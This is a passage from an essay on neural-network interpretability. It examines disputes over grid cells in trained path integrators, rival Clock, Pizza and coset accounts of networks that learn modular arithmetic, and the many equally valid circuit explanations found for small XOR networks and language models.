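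Schaeffer and colleagues found that several published papers described targets with the equally high bump, but the papers' code used a different formula, similar to a wider bump with less height. When the researchers trained networks on targets that matched the published description, the networks did not form lattices.

In the third row, the strongest ripple has a spacing of about 6.5 times the width of the bump, so a bump 12 centimetres wide gives ripples about 78 centimetres apart. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that the lattice spacing in trained networks increased with the bump width that the programmer had chosen, so the spacing can't count as a prediction about the brain. Real grid cells come in groups, and the spacing increases by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one group to the next, but almost every trained network that formed lattices had only one group.

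Real place cells don't have a negative surround, their firing fields vary in size, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several fields and a range of field sizes, networks learned to track their position just as accurately, but the lattices disappeared.

### Whether the grids are for path integration

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reply in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that these results are consistent with their theory, and that lattices robustly appear or fail to appear as the theory predicts. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues respond in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks trained to path-integrate almost never develop grid-like activity unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

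The reply is a fair defence of the theory as an account of when networks form lattices. The theory can explain, for example, why simple bumps fail. The two groups disagree about how well it predicts success. Schaeffer and colleagues searched the range of target shapes that the theory allows and found that most networks there didn't form lattices either. In one part of the search, only one of 1,086 runs did better than networks with the usual successful target, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly. More runs could resolve this disagreement, preferably with settings that both groups accept in advance.

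But the reply gives much less support to the claim that grid cells are for path integration. If lattices depend on the shape of the targets, learning to path-integrate doesn't explain them by itself. On the selected-effect account, the function of a lattice unit in these networks seems to be helping to produce bumps with surrounds. Researchers who credited path integration were assuming that the network had been optimised for only one thing. Varying the targets was the right way to test that assumption, and it showed that the assumption was false.

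Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that different objectives can have the same best solution, and that one objective can have several equally good ones. So even if every network trained to path-integrate had formed lattices, the brain might have formed them for another reason. Training more networks can't rule this out, so experimenters would have to study animals, for instance by disrupting grid cells and testing whether the animals then lose track of their position in the dark.

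It would be equally hasty to conclude that grid cells are *not* for path integration. Thousands of networks tracked position without lattices, but lattices could still help where they occur, just as feathers help birds fly even though bats fly without them. Even in the artificial networks, nobody can tell whether the lattice units help track position until someone removes them from a network that has them and measures its errors.

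Advocates of these models also point out that the models predict recordings from real neurons. Sorscher and colleagues report that trained networks fit such recordings significantly better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled by similar results for mice, since the networks contained few grid cells and used unrealistic targets. They suspect that some networks do well because their activity varies in more independent ways, which makes it easier for a statistical model to find a good fit. In their own networks, more varied activity correlated with higher published scores, though they caution that this is only a correlation. If they are right, a network can predict neurons well without sharing the brain's purpose or even its mechanism.

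Researchers have since tried to train networks without targets shaped by a programmer. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a network to path-integrate and estimated its position directly from the patterns that its output units learned. The output units came to resemble place cells, and earlier units responded to boundaries, but no grid-like units appeared. The method still makes a smaller assumption, because the formula for estimating position was inspired by how place cells fire, so the appearance of place-like units is less surprising than it might seem.

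Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out explaining lattices by their purpose, but they think that purpose would have to include more than path integration. They suggest that lattices might emerge more reliably if a network also had to encode a very large number of positions and correct its own errors. In their recent review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), Dorrell and Whittington still interpret grid cells as accurate codes for path integration, subject to biological constraints. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it uses the constraints to explain part of what earlier papers explained by the task.

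### Place cells in networks that don't navigate

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested whether cells that seem specialised for navigation can appear in networks that have nothing to do with navigation. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures in 24 directions from each of 289 locations within a square area. They showed the pictures to several networks trained to recognise objects in photographs and, for comparison, to untrained versions with random weights.

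The researchers tested each network's hidden units against the criteria neuroscientists use to identify place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a certain way) and border cells (which fire near a wall). Many units met the criteria, often for more than one kind of cell. Even the untrained networks contained such units.

This could happen because the view changes gradually as the camera moves. A unit with random weights that is active at one location will therefore usually be active at neighbouring locations too, and because of ReLU it may be inactive everywhere else. A map of its activity across the room would then look like that of a place cell.

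Luo and colleagues also trained simple linear decoders to work out the camera's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall from the units' activations. Decoders trained on only 30% of the locations did far better than chance, including on untrained networks. The researchers then left out the units that looked most like place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, and trained new decoders on the rest. Performance hardly changed, even when they left out a large proportion of these units, and leaving out the same number at random had much the same effect. Performance fell more when they left out the units on which the original decoders had relied most, though the new decoders could still extract some information.

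The "place cells" in an untrained network have no selected-effect function. A researcher who infers from a unit's activity map that the unit is for navigation is assuming a purpose, because the map would be the same if the unit were for nothing. A random network is a good check on this inference, and interpretability researchers have adopted similar checks for language models.

But Luo and colleagues go further when they call such cells "superfluous" to spatial cognition. Their networks never had to navigate. Leaving a unit out of a decoder's input doesn't disable the unit inside a working system, and training a new decoder lets other units make up for the loss. The experiment therefore shows that information about location is spread widely across the units. It doesn't test what Harding calls use, so whether a navigating system would depend on its place cells remains open.

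The reviews eLife published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* make this objection. One reviewer says Luo and colleagues would need to disable the spatially tuned units in a network that actually navigates, then test whether it could still navigate. The reviewer adds that neuroscientists don't rely on tuning alone, because some have manipulated such cells in animals. Another points out that an animal's place cells keep working in the dark, when a network that only processes images would have no useful input.

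The reviewers also doubt that the units are much like the real cells. Most units that responded to location also depended on the direction of view, which is true of fewer cells in the hippocampus, and the apparent border cells may have been responding to a wall seen from a particular angle. The study found no grid cells, so it doesn't bear directly on the dispute about path integration.

Luo and colleagues reply that they never meant to model the brain. They offer their networks as a null hypothesis, which neuroscientists should rule out before claiming that a newly discovered type of cell has a special role. This demand is sensible, but they haven't shown that the null hypothesis explains real place cells. To do that, they would have to measure neurons and untrained networks by the same standard and find that the neurons were no more sharply or reliably tuned.

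One reviewer also questions whether the name "place cell" implies a purpose. Neuroscientists disagree about whether these cells serve memory, navigation or several functions, but they all use the name because it describes where the cells fire. If that is all the name means, finding place cells in an untrained network is no more paradoxical than finding a curve detector that isn't for detecting curves. The problem arises when someone treats the name as an explanation, which is easier to do with "spatial cell" than with a plain description of the activity map.

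## Rival accounts of networks that learn modular addition

Nobody designed the parts of a network that learns simple arithmetic, whereas people did design the parts of the 6502 chip. But unlike with most trained networks, mathematicians understand the task completely, and researchers can run the network on every possible input. Interpretability researchers rarely get better conditions, yet several teams have explained such networks in different ways.

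The usual task is addition modulo *p*, in which the numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1 and then start again, like the hours on a clock. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. The network receives *a* and *b*, scores each possible answer *c*, and outputs the highest-scoring one.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention heads and a hidden layer of 512 units. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

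Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotation. It first places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* goes *ka*/*p* of the way round, so with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the number 5 is 5/7 of a turn from the start and 4 is 4/7. Turning through both angles makes 9/7 of a turn, which ends at the same point as 2/7. The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so to add the angles it has to multiply:

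cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For 5 and 4, this is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, which is the cosine of 2/7 of a turn. A similar formula gives the sine. For each possible answer, the network then turns back by the angle for *c* and takes the cosine of what remains:

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

If *c* is right, the remainder is 0 and the score is 1. But at *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, so a small imprecision could lead to a wrong answer. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and its neighbours.

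| Answer to 5 + 4 modulo 7 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each wrong answer gets the same three values in a different order. There are 56 frequencies modulo 113, but the network relied on only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

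Much of the evidence comes from the weights. Nanda and colleagues reproduced the weights between the hidden units and the scores almost exactly from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation. Ablation supported the same conclusion, since removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, and keeping only those five reduced it by 70%.

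They also measured, throughout training, how well the network did with only these frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. The network spent about 1,400 passes through the data memorising. Over the next 8,000, it depended increasingly on the five frequencies, even for pairs it had memorised, but barely improved on new ones. It then lost the memorised answers and started to get new pairs right. Training included a penalty on large weights, and without some such penalty the networks didn't grok. A selected-effect theorist could therefore say that the frequencies are there because they produce the training answers with smaller weights than memorising does.

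*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues found the products they expected in the hidden layer but did not explain how the layer computes them. The hidden units only add up their inputs and apply ReLU, which is not an obvious way to multiply.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Attention heads can multiply because they scale the information they pass on by weights that depend on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and all equal. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly, and both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary transformer added angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock algorithm. The other transformer averaged the two points, giving the point halfway between them, inside the circle.

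Modulo 7, for example, 1 + 1, 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all equal 2. At frequency 1, the halfway points of these pairs lie on one straight line through the centre, on both sides of it. Each other sum has its own line. The network has to find the line nearest to a halfway point, or equivalently the pair of opposite slices the point falls in, so Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm. The algorithm needs absolute values, which two ReLU units can compute, but no multiplication.

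The method works badly when *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is then close to the centre and so to every line. The Pizza score therefore contains an extra factor that depends on *a* − *b*:

Clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

| Sum modulo 7, at *k* = 1 | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
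|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They divided the spread of scores for right answers among pairs with the same *a* − *b* by the spread across all pairs. This ratio should be low for a Pizza, and it was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also checked whether making the same small change to the point for *a* or the point for *b* had the same effect on a score, as it should if the network uses only their average. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%.

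Finally, they removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. With one circle, the network was right on only a third of pairs and failed completely at certain values of *a* − *b*, as expected of a Pizza. An ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b* in this way.

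The network with fixed attention also had three extra circles, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circles lay close together. The extra circles would be good at the sums that the main circles handle poorly, but they now contribute little. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the extra three alone gave 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training to make up for the main ones' weakness, and that the penalty on large weights later made them unimportant.

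Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs. They found Pizzas when attention was weak, Clocks when it was strong, and some networks that fell between the two and may use both algorithms on different circles. Most of their networks were neither Clocks nor Pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6 to 12% of the deeper ones, met their criterion for placing numbers on circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, but Zhong and colleagues left detailed study of these to later work.

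### Matrices or cosets

The numbers 0 to *p* − 1 form a group under addition modulo *p*. A group is roughly a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called S5. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use a single algorithm for all such groups, based on representation theory. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer *c*. The sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries reaches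 its maximum when *c* is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), twice the Clock score, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

In their main S5 network, two of the patterns predicted by this theory accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only those two reduced the network's error by 70%. They also reported finding the multiplied matrices in the hidden layer.

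Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S5 and could not find them, although they had noticed the same patterns at first. When they plotted the pre-ReLU values of individual hidden units, they saw that many units took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. One coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5.

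Two successive rearrangements have this effect only if the first moves the object to some place *m* and the second moves whatever is in *m* to place 5. A unit can check this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts the object and subtracts the value of the place from which the second fills place 5. The result is 0 only if the two places match. ReLU also turns negative results into 0, so one unit misses some mismatches, but another with the signs reversed detects them. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place are enough to identify all 120 rearrangements.

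In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on the larger group S6, dividing the inputs into the cosets of some smaller group reduced the variation within blocks for over 99% of units, usually to almost nothing. Stander and colleagues also tested their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of the values from one input reduced accuracy from almost 100% to zero, while reversing both left it unchanged, as expected if the two values have to cancel. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value reduced the error. Their account predicts this, since an absolute value detects mismatches in both directions, but Chughtai and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect it.

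Stander and colleagues could also explain most of the earlier evidence. They proved that a network that counts the cosets shared by the right answer and each candidate will produce scores that correlate with the sums of diagonal entries. The pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in the scores was therefore real, but it did not show that the network multiplies matrices.

### Comparing explanations by what they prove

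*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) judged explanations of a network by how much they help someone prove about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced this method on networks that find the largest of several numbers. Trying every input is enough to establish a small network's accuracy, but a good explanation should make a quicker proof possible.

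Suppose an analyst says that a network adds modulo 7 with a three-frequency Clock, and builds an idealised network that does exactly this. The idealised network scores the right answer 3.5 higher than any other, and checking one pair of inputs establishes this for all 49 because the scores depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. The analyst then calculates a limit on how much the gap between two scores can differ between the real network and the idealised one. If the limit is 1, the real network must always be right, but a limit of 4 wouldn't prove this, even if the network never makes a mistake.

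Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five objects (the group S5). Testing a network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations took 2.2 seconds, and every network was always right. Using the coset account alone, they couldn't prove that any network got even one pair right. A proof based on their own account took 0.75 seconds per network and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100.

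Wu and colleagues combine the earlier accounts and add an explanation of how the hidden units work together. The matrices of some representations move a set of points onto one another, as the symmetries of a tetrahedron rearrange its corners. One representation of S5 has five such points, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each hidden unit deals with one pair of points, and a complete circuit includes every pair. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's response to one input has the form they describe exactly when it fits both Chughtai and colleagues' description and Stander and colleagues'.

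This also solved a puzzle left by Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned this representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. By Wu and colleagues' count, the more common representation needs a circuit of at least 25 units and the other at least 100.

The proofs failed completely for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks lacked something their account required, such as some of the pairs of points. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so without the failed proofs the researchers might have concluded that they understood them all.

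They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not use cosets as described, and got results in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed, although failing them could have refuted it. Interventions also don't measure how simple an explanation is, whereas proofs of this kind reward accuracy and simplicity together, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes.

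A failed proof is also weak evidence, because it depends on how someone translated an informal explanation into a calculation. Wu and colleagues admit that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they translated the coset account, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it explains nothing. Their test is also relative to a capacity in Cummins's sense, because it measures how well an explanation accounts for right answers. Explaining how the networks memorise would require a different proof.

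### One algorithm for all of them

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm. The paper models this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone identify a number from its remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so each remainder narrows the answer to one coset.

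The theorem works here because 91 is 7 × 13, but the moduli 59 and 113 are prime and can't be factored this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a run of numbers that are neighbours on the circle for some frequency. Modulo 7, a cosine wave of frequency 2 is positive for 0, 3 and 4, which are neighbours on that circle. A unit that follows this wave narrows down the answer only roughly, but several frequencies together identify it.

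They trained fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers. In every network's first layer, whether the design favoured Clocks or Pizzas, the input to nearly every unit was close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. Over a wide range of settings, replacing the units with such waves did not reduce accuracy. This suggests that the hidden units of Clocks and Pizzas differ less than Zhong and colleagues' description implies.

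McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives four random frequencies at least an even chance of scoring the right answer 4 and every wrong answer below 3.6. That fits well with the five frequencies Nanda and colleagues found, and it explains why different networks can use different frequencies.

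The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is less convincing. Any wave is highest over a run of neighbours on its own circle, so units that follow waves respond to approximate cosets by definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Networks that add modulo 66 provide better evidence, because exact cosets exist there and the networks preferred frequencies that produce them. But the theorem works because exact remainders leave only one possible answer, and the approximate version lacks this property. The extension of the claim to permutations also relies mainly on Stander and colleagues' coset circuits, which Wu and colleagues had found to be an incomplete explanation.

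The differences remain in later work. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) still describes Clocks as adding angles and Pizzas as adding points. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that simple fully connected networks spread the full range of frequencies across their units, as in the modulo 7 table. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn where to place its inputs, reduces the number of frequencies to a handful, but they don't know why.

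### Whether the accounts conflict

The Clock and the Pizza can't both describe the same circle in the same network, because the circle's scores either vary with *a* − *b* or don't. But Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues were mostly describing different networks, so both can be right. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by the pattern in its scores, because real circuits take more complicated steps than their worked example. Even "Pizza" therefore covers several mechanisms.

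The right amount of detail depends on the question. McCracken and colleagues' description is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus, but not which sums it will get wrong if it loses a circle. The facts at a given level of detail don't depend on which level a researcher chooses. For example, a researcher who called the network with fixed attention a Clock would be wrong about which sums it does worst on.

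The dispute over S5 was more direct because both teams were explaining the same kind of network. Their explanations were incomplete and mostly compatible, but they disagreed about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, each unit compares a number from one input with a number from the other, without multiplying anything. Only the units' combined output depends on the two rearrangements as a product of matrices would. On that account, Chughtai and colleagues were nearly right about what the layer produces but wrong about how it does so, while Stander and colleagues were right about the units but couldn't explain why the sum of the units' outputs gives the right answer.

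### How known mathematics guided the search

Every team found mathematics that it already knew, which is not suspicious in itself. Anyone can write any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 as a sum of waves, so the fact that waves can describe Nanda and colleagues' network is only weak evidence for their account. The much stronger evidence is that five frequencies were enough, because a network that had only memorised its answers would have needed many more.

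But familiar mathematics did affect what the researchers looked for and when they stopped looking. Chughtai and colleagues generalised Nanda and colleagues' rotations, looked for the matrices this suggested, and found patterns that fitted. McCracken and colleagues say they expected to find the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Early results seemed to confirm it, but the networks also used many frequencies that did not match exact cosets, and the units with those frequencies behaved no differently from the rest, so they broadened the idea of a coset to include them. That was a reasonable response to the data, but it also resembles the adaptationists' habit of adjusting a favoured explanation in order to keep it, which Gould and Lewontin criticised.

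*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as what month comes six months after August with the same base-10 machinery it uses for ordinary addition. Someone who had studied only small networks would probably have looked for a representation of the twelve months as a circle.

Researchers can guard against this by testing explanations in ways that don't depend on anybody having thought of a better one. Wu and colleagues' failed proofs showed that something was missing before anyone knew what it was. New tasks could also reveal gaps. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks like Stander and colleagues' on other combinations of rearrangements, such as undoing *a*, then doing *b*, then doing *a*. Researchers could test whether an account developed for plain multiplication predicts what those networks learn.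 None of these studies tried to count every explanation that would fit a network, which is feasible only for much smaller networks. But the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their numbers didn't form circles would be a good place to look for anything the familiar mathematics doesn't explain.

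## Counting every valid explanation of a network that computes XOR

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates how many explanations of one network can pass the same tests. It uses networks so small that a computer can check nearly every explanation of a given kind. The main example is a network that learned XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

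Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations are identifiable. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. If two numbers add up to 10, for example, the total doesn't identify either of them. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria. They found no earlier work on circuits that stated the assumption that explanations are identifiable, but many researchers write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one.

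### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

An explanation here consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Some researchers look for the location first, by finding a circuit that gives the same outputs as the whole network when everything else is removed. They then interpret the circuit's units. In the XOR network, an interpretation assigns each unit a logic gate and a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0. The interpretation is consistent if each unit's gate, applied to the 1s and 0s of the units that feed into it, always gives that unit's own 1 or 0.

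Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for units that could carry out its steps. They test each placement of the steps with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input while setting a unit to the value it had on another. Suppose the algorithm computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and then checks that both are true. When a researcher intervenes on the unit for "at least one input is 1", the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same replacement. XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 ordered pairs of them, so a perfect placement has to pass 16 tests for every step.

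### Tens of thousands of explanations

The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, about 45,500 in total. In the algorithm-first search, they tried only two algorithms but found perfect placements for both, 159 in total.

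To avoid inflating these numbers, the researchers didn't count an interpretation twice if it only swapped the labels 0 and 1, and they ignored gates that might be spread over several units. Still, many of the explanations differ very little. For a second XOR network, they list 24 interpretations of a single circuit, some of which differ only in their reading of a unit that doesn't affect the output. The same network had perfect placements for four formulas, but two of them, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", have steps that sort the inputs into the same groups with 0 and 1 reversed. The totals therefore overstate the number of importantly different explanations, though some of the differences are real.

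### Two readings of the same circuit

In the circuit with 24 interpretations, two units in the first hidden layer, here called P and Q, receive the inputs. In one interpretation, P computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and Q computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. In another, P computes NOR and Q computes NAND. In both, a later unit R is 0 only when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, and the output is the opposite of R.

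| Inputs | P and Q if P is NAND | P and Q if P is NOR | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both interpretations are consistent because each unit has more than two levels of activation. P is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are. A cut-off of −0.003 separates the lowest level from the others, which makes P a NAND gate. A cut-off of 0.321 separates the highest level from the others, which makes it a NOR gate. An analyst who didn't have to reduce activations to 0 or 1 could say that P roughly counts the inputs that are 1, which would be a better description than either gate.

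Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. These two interpretations are also incompatible in a stronger sense, because they predict different results for an experiment that the consistency criterion doesn't require, and at least one prediction must be wrong. The experiment runs the circuit on the inputs 0, 1, for which it outputs 1, and then replaces P's activation with the one it has on 0, 0. If P is a NAND gate, its value stays 1, so the output should not change. If P is a NOR gate, its value changes from 0 to 1, R becomes 1, and the output should fall to 0.

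The algorithm-first search gives some indirect evidence for the interpretation in which Q is the NAND gate. All 12 perfect placements in this network put "both inputs are 1", or its opposite, in Q. The evidence is indirect because those tests used the whole network, not just this circuit. They also allowed "at least one input is 1" to be in either P or a third unit. Interventions therefore removed only some of the ambiguity.

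### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on simple logic gates, with between two and five units in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

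Learning several tasks had the opposite effect. With three units in each hidden layer, networks that learned more gates at once had fewer explanations for them, although the decline was no longer statistically significant after four gates. The researchers had expected this, because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more units, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

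Imperfect training doesn't seem to be the main cause of the ambiguity. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the remaining circuits had so many more interpretations that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. The researchers even found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance. Passing these tests therefore can't be enough to show that a unit has a selected-effect function.

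The largest network in the study, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, had two hidden layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues searched only the part from the first three-unit layer onwards and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its output. Each can be joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many. This suggests that the ambiguity persists with more realistic data. But it is weak evidence about larger networks, because the part they searched was no bigger than some of their toy networks, and they didn't try to interpret the circuits.

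### Many circuits in language models

Others have since found multiple circuits for the same task in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They found one subset of connections that could do this, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two subsets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. When they kept either subset and set every other connection to zero, the model always rated the right name as more likely than the wrong one.

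Disjoint circuits can also exist within a small group of units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changed small language models' answers to two-step questions by altering 12 selected units, and then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Altering the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, altering either of two subsets with no unit in common was enough to change it. This happened more often when the model was less confident of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results.

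However, two circuits with different connections can do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, so the circuits were less specialised than they looked. A core of shared connections accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Makou and colleagues compare the remaining connections to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels, which are also by-products, but attribute them to the search for circuits rather than to training. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven of the analyst's choices, reports instead that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to compare how circuits behave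 as well as count them.

### Possible remedies

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough, since an entirely different explanation might need only one more unit. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation. It also can't decide between equally simple explanations. If the toy fire alarm uses both unit A and its duplicate C, a circuit of A and B is as simple as one of C and B, and each works on its own.

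A stricter causal criterion does better in this case. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. An explanation that mentions only A and B fails this test, because C can set off the alarm without A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 position paper that builds on the XOR study, recommends running more tests whenever several mechanisms are each sufficient, usually through more targeted interventions. Running fewer tests can't narrow the candidates, because every explanation that passes the longer list also passes the shorter one. But interventions don't guarantee a unique answer. All 159 placements in the first XOR network passed them, and passing becomes far easier if analysts can translate activations into an algorithm's variables however they like.

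Researchers can also require an explanation to satisfy several criteria. An experiment by Yavuz with questions about capital cities shows why this is useful. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect either, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference for the right answer depended on these units, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

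The most radical remedy is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist could accept any explanation that helps predict or control the network. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different quantities but make identical predictions. That comparison suits explanations that no possible experiment could tell apart, but the two interpretations of P and Q make different predictions.

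*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason not to expect a unique interpretation: interpretations depend on a chosen level of detail. At the extreme, a circuit counts as an interpretation of itself. The point is correct, but it can't explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a sensible compromise, in which researchers state which questions an explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. Which explanations are best is then a matter of fact, and if several are equally good, the researchers should report all of them. Someone who thinks functions are relative to an interest can accept this, and so can a realist, who needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. A list of 45,000 explanations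 would be useless in itself, but researchers could use it to find what the explanations have in common. In the second XOR network, for example, all the perfect placements agreed about Q but not about P.

### Which claims an experiment can settle

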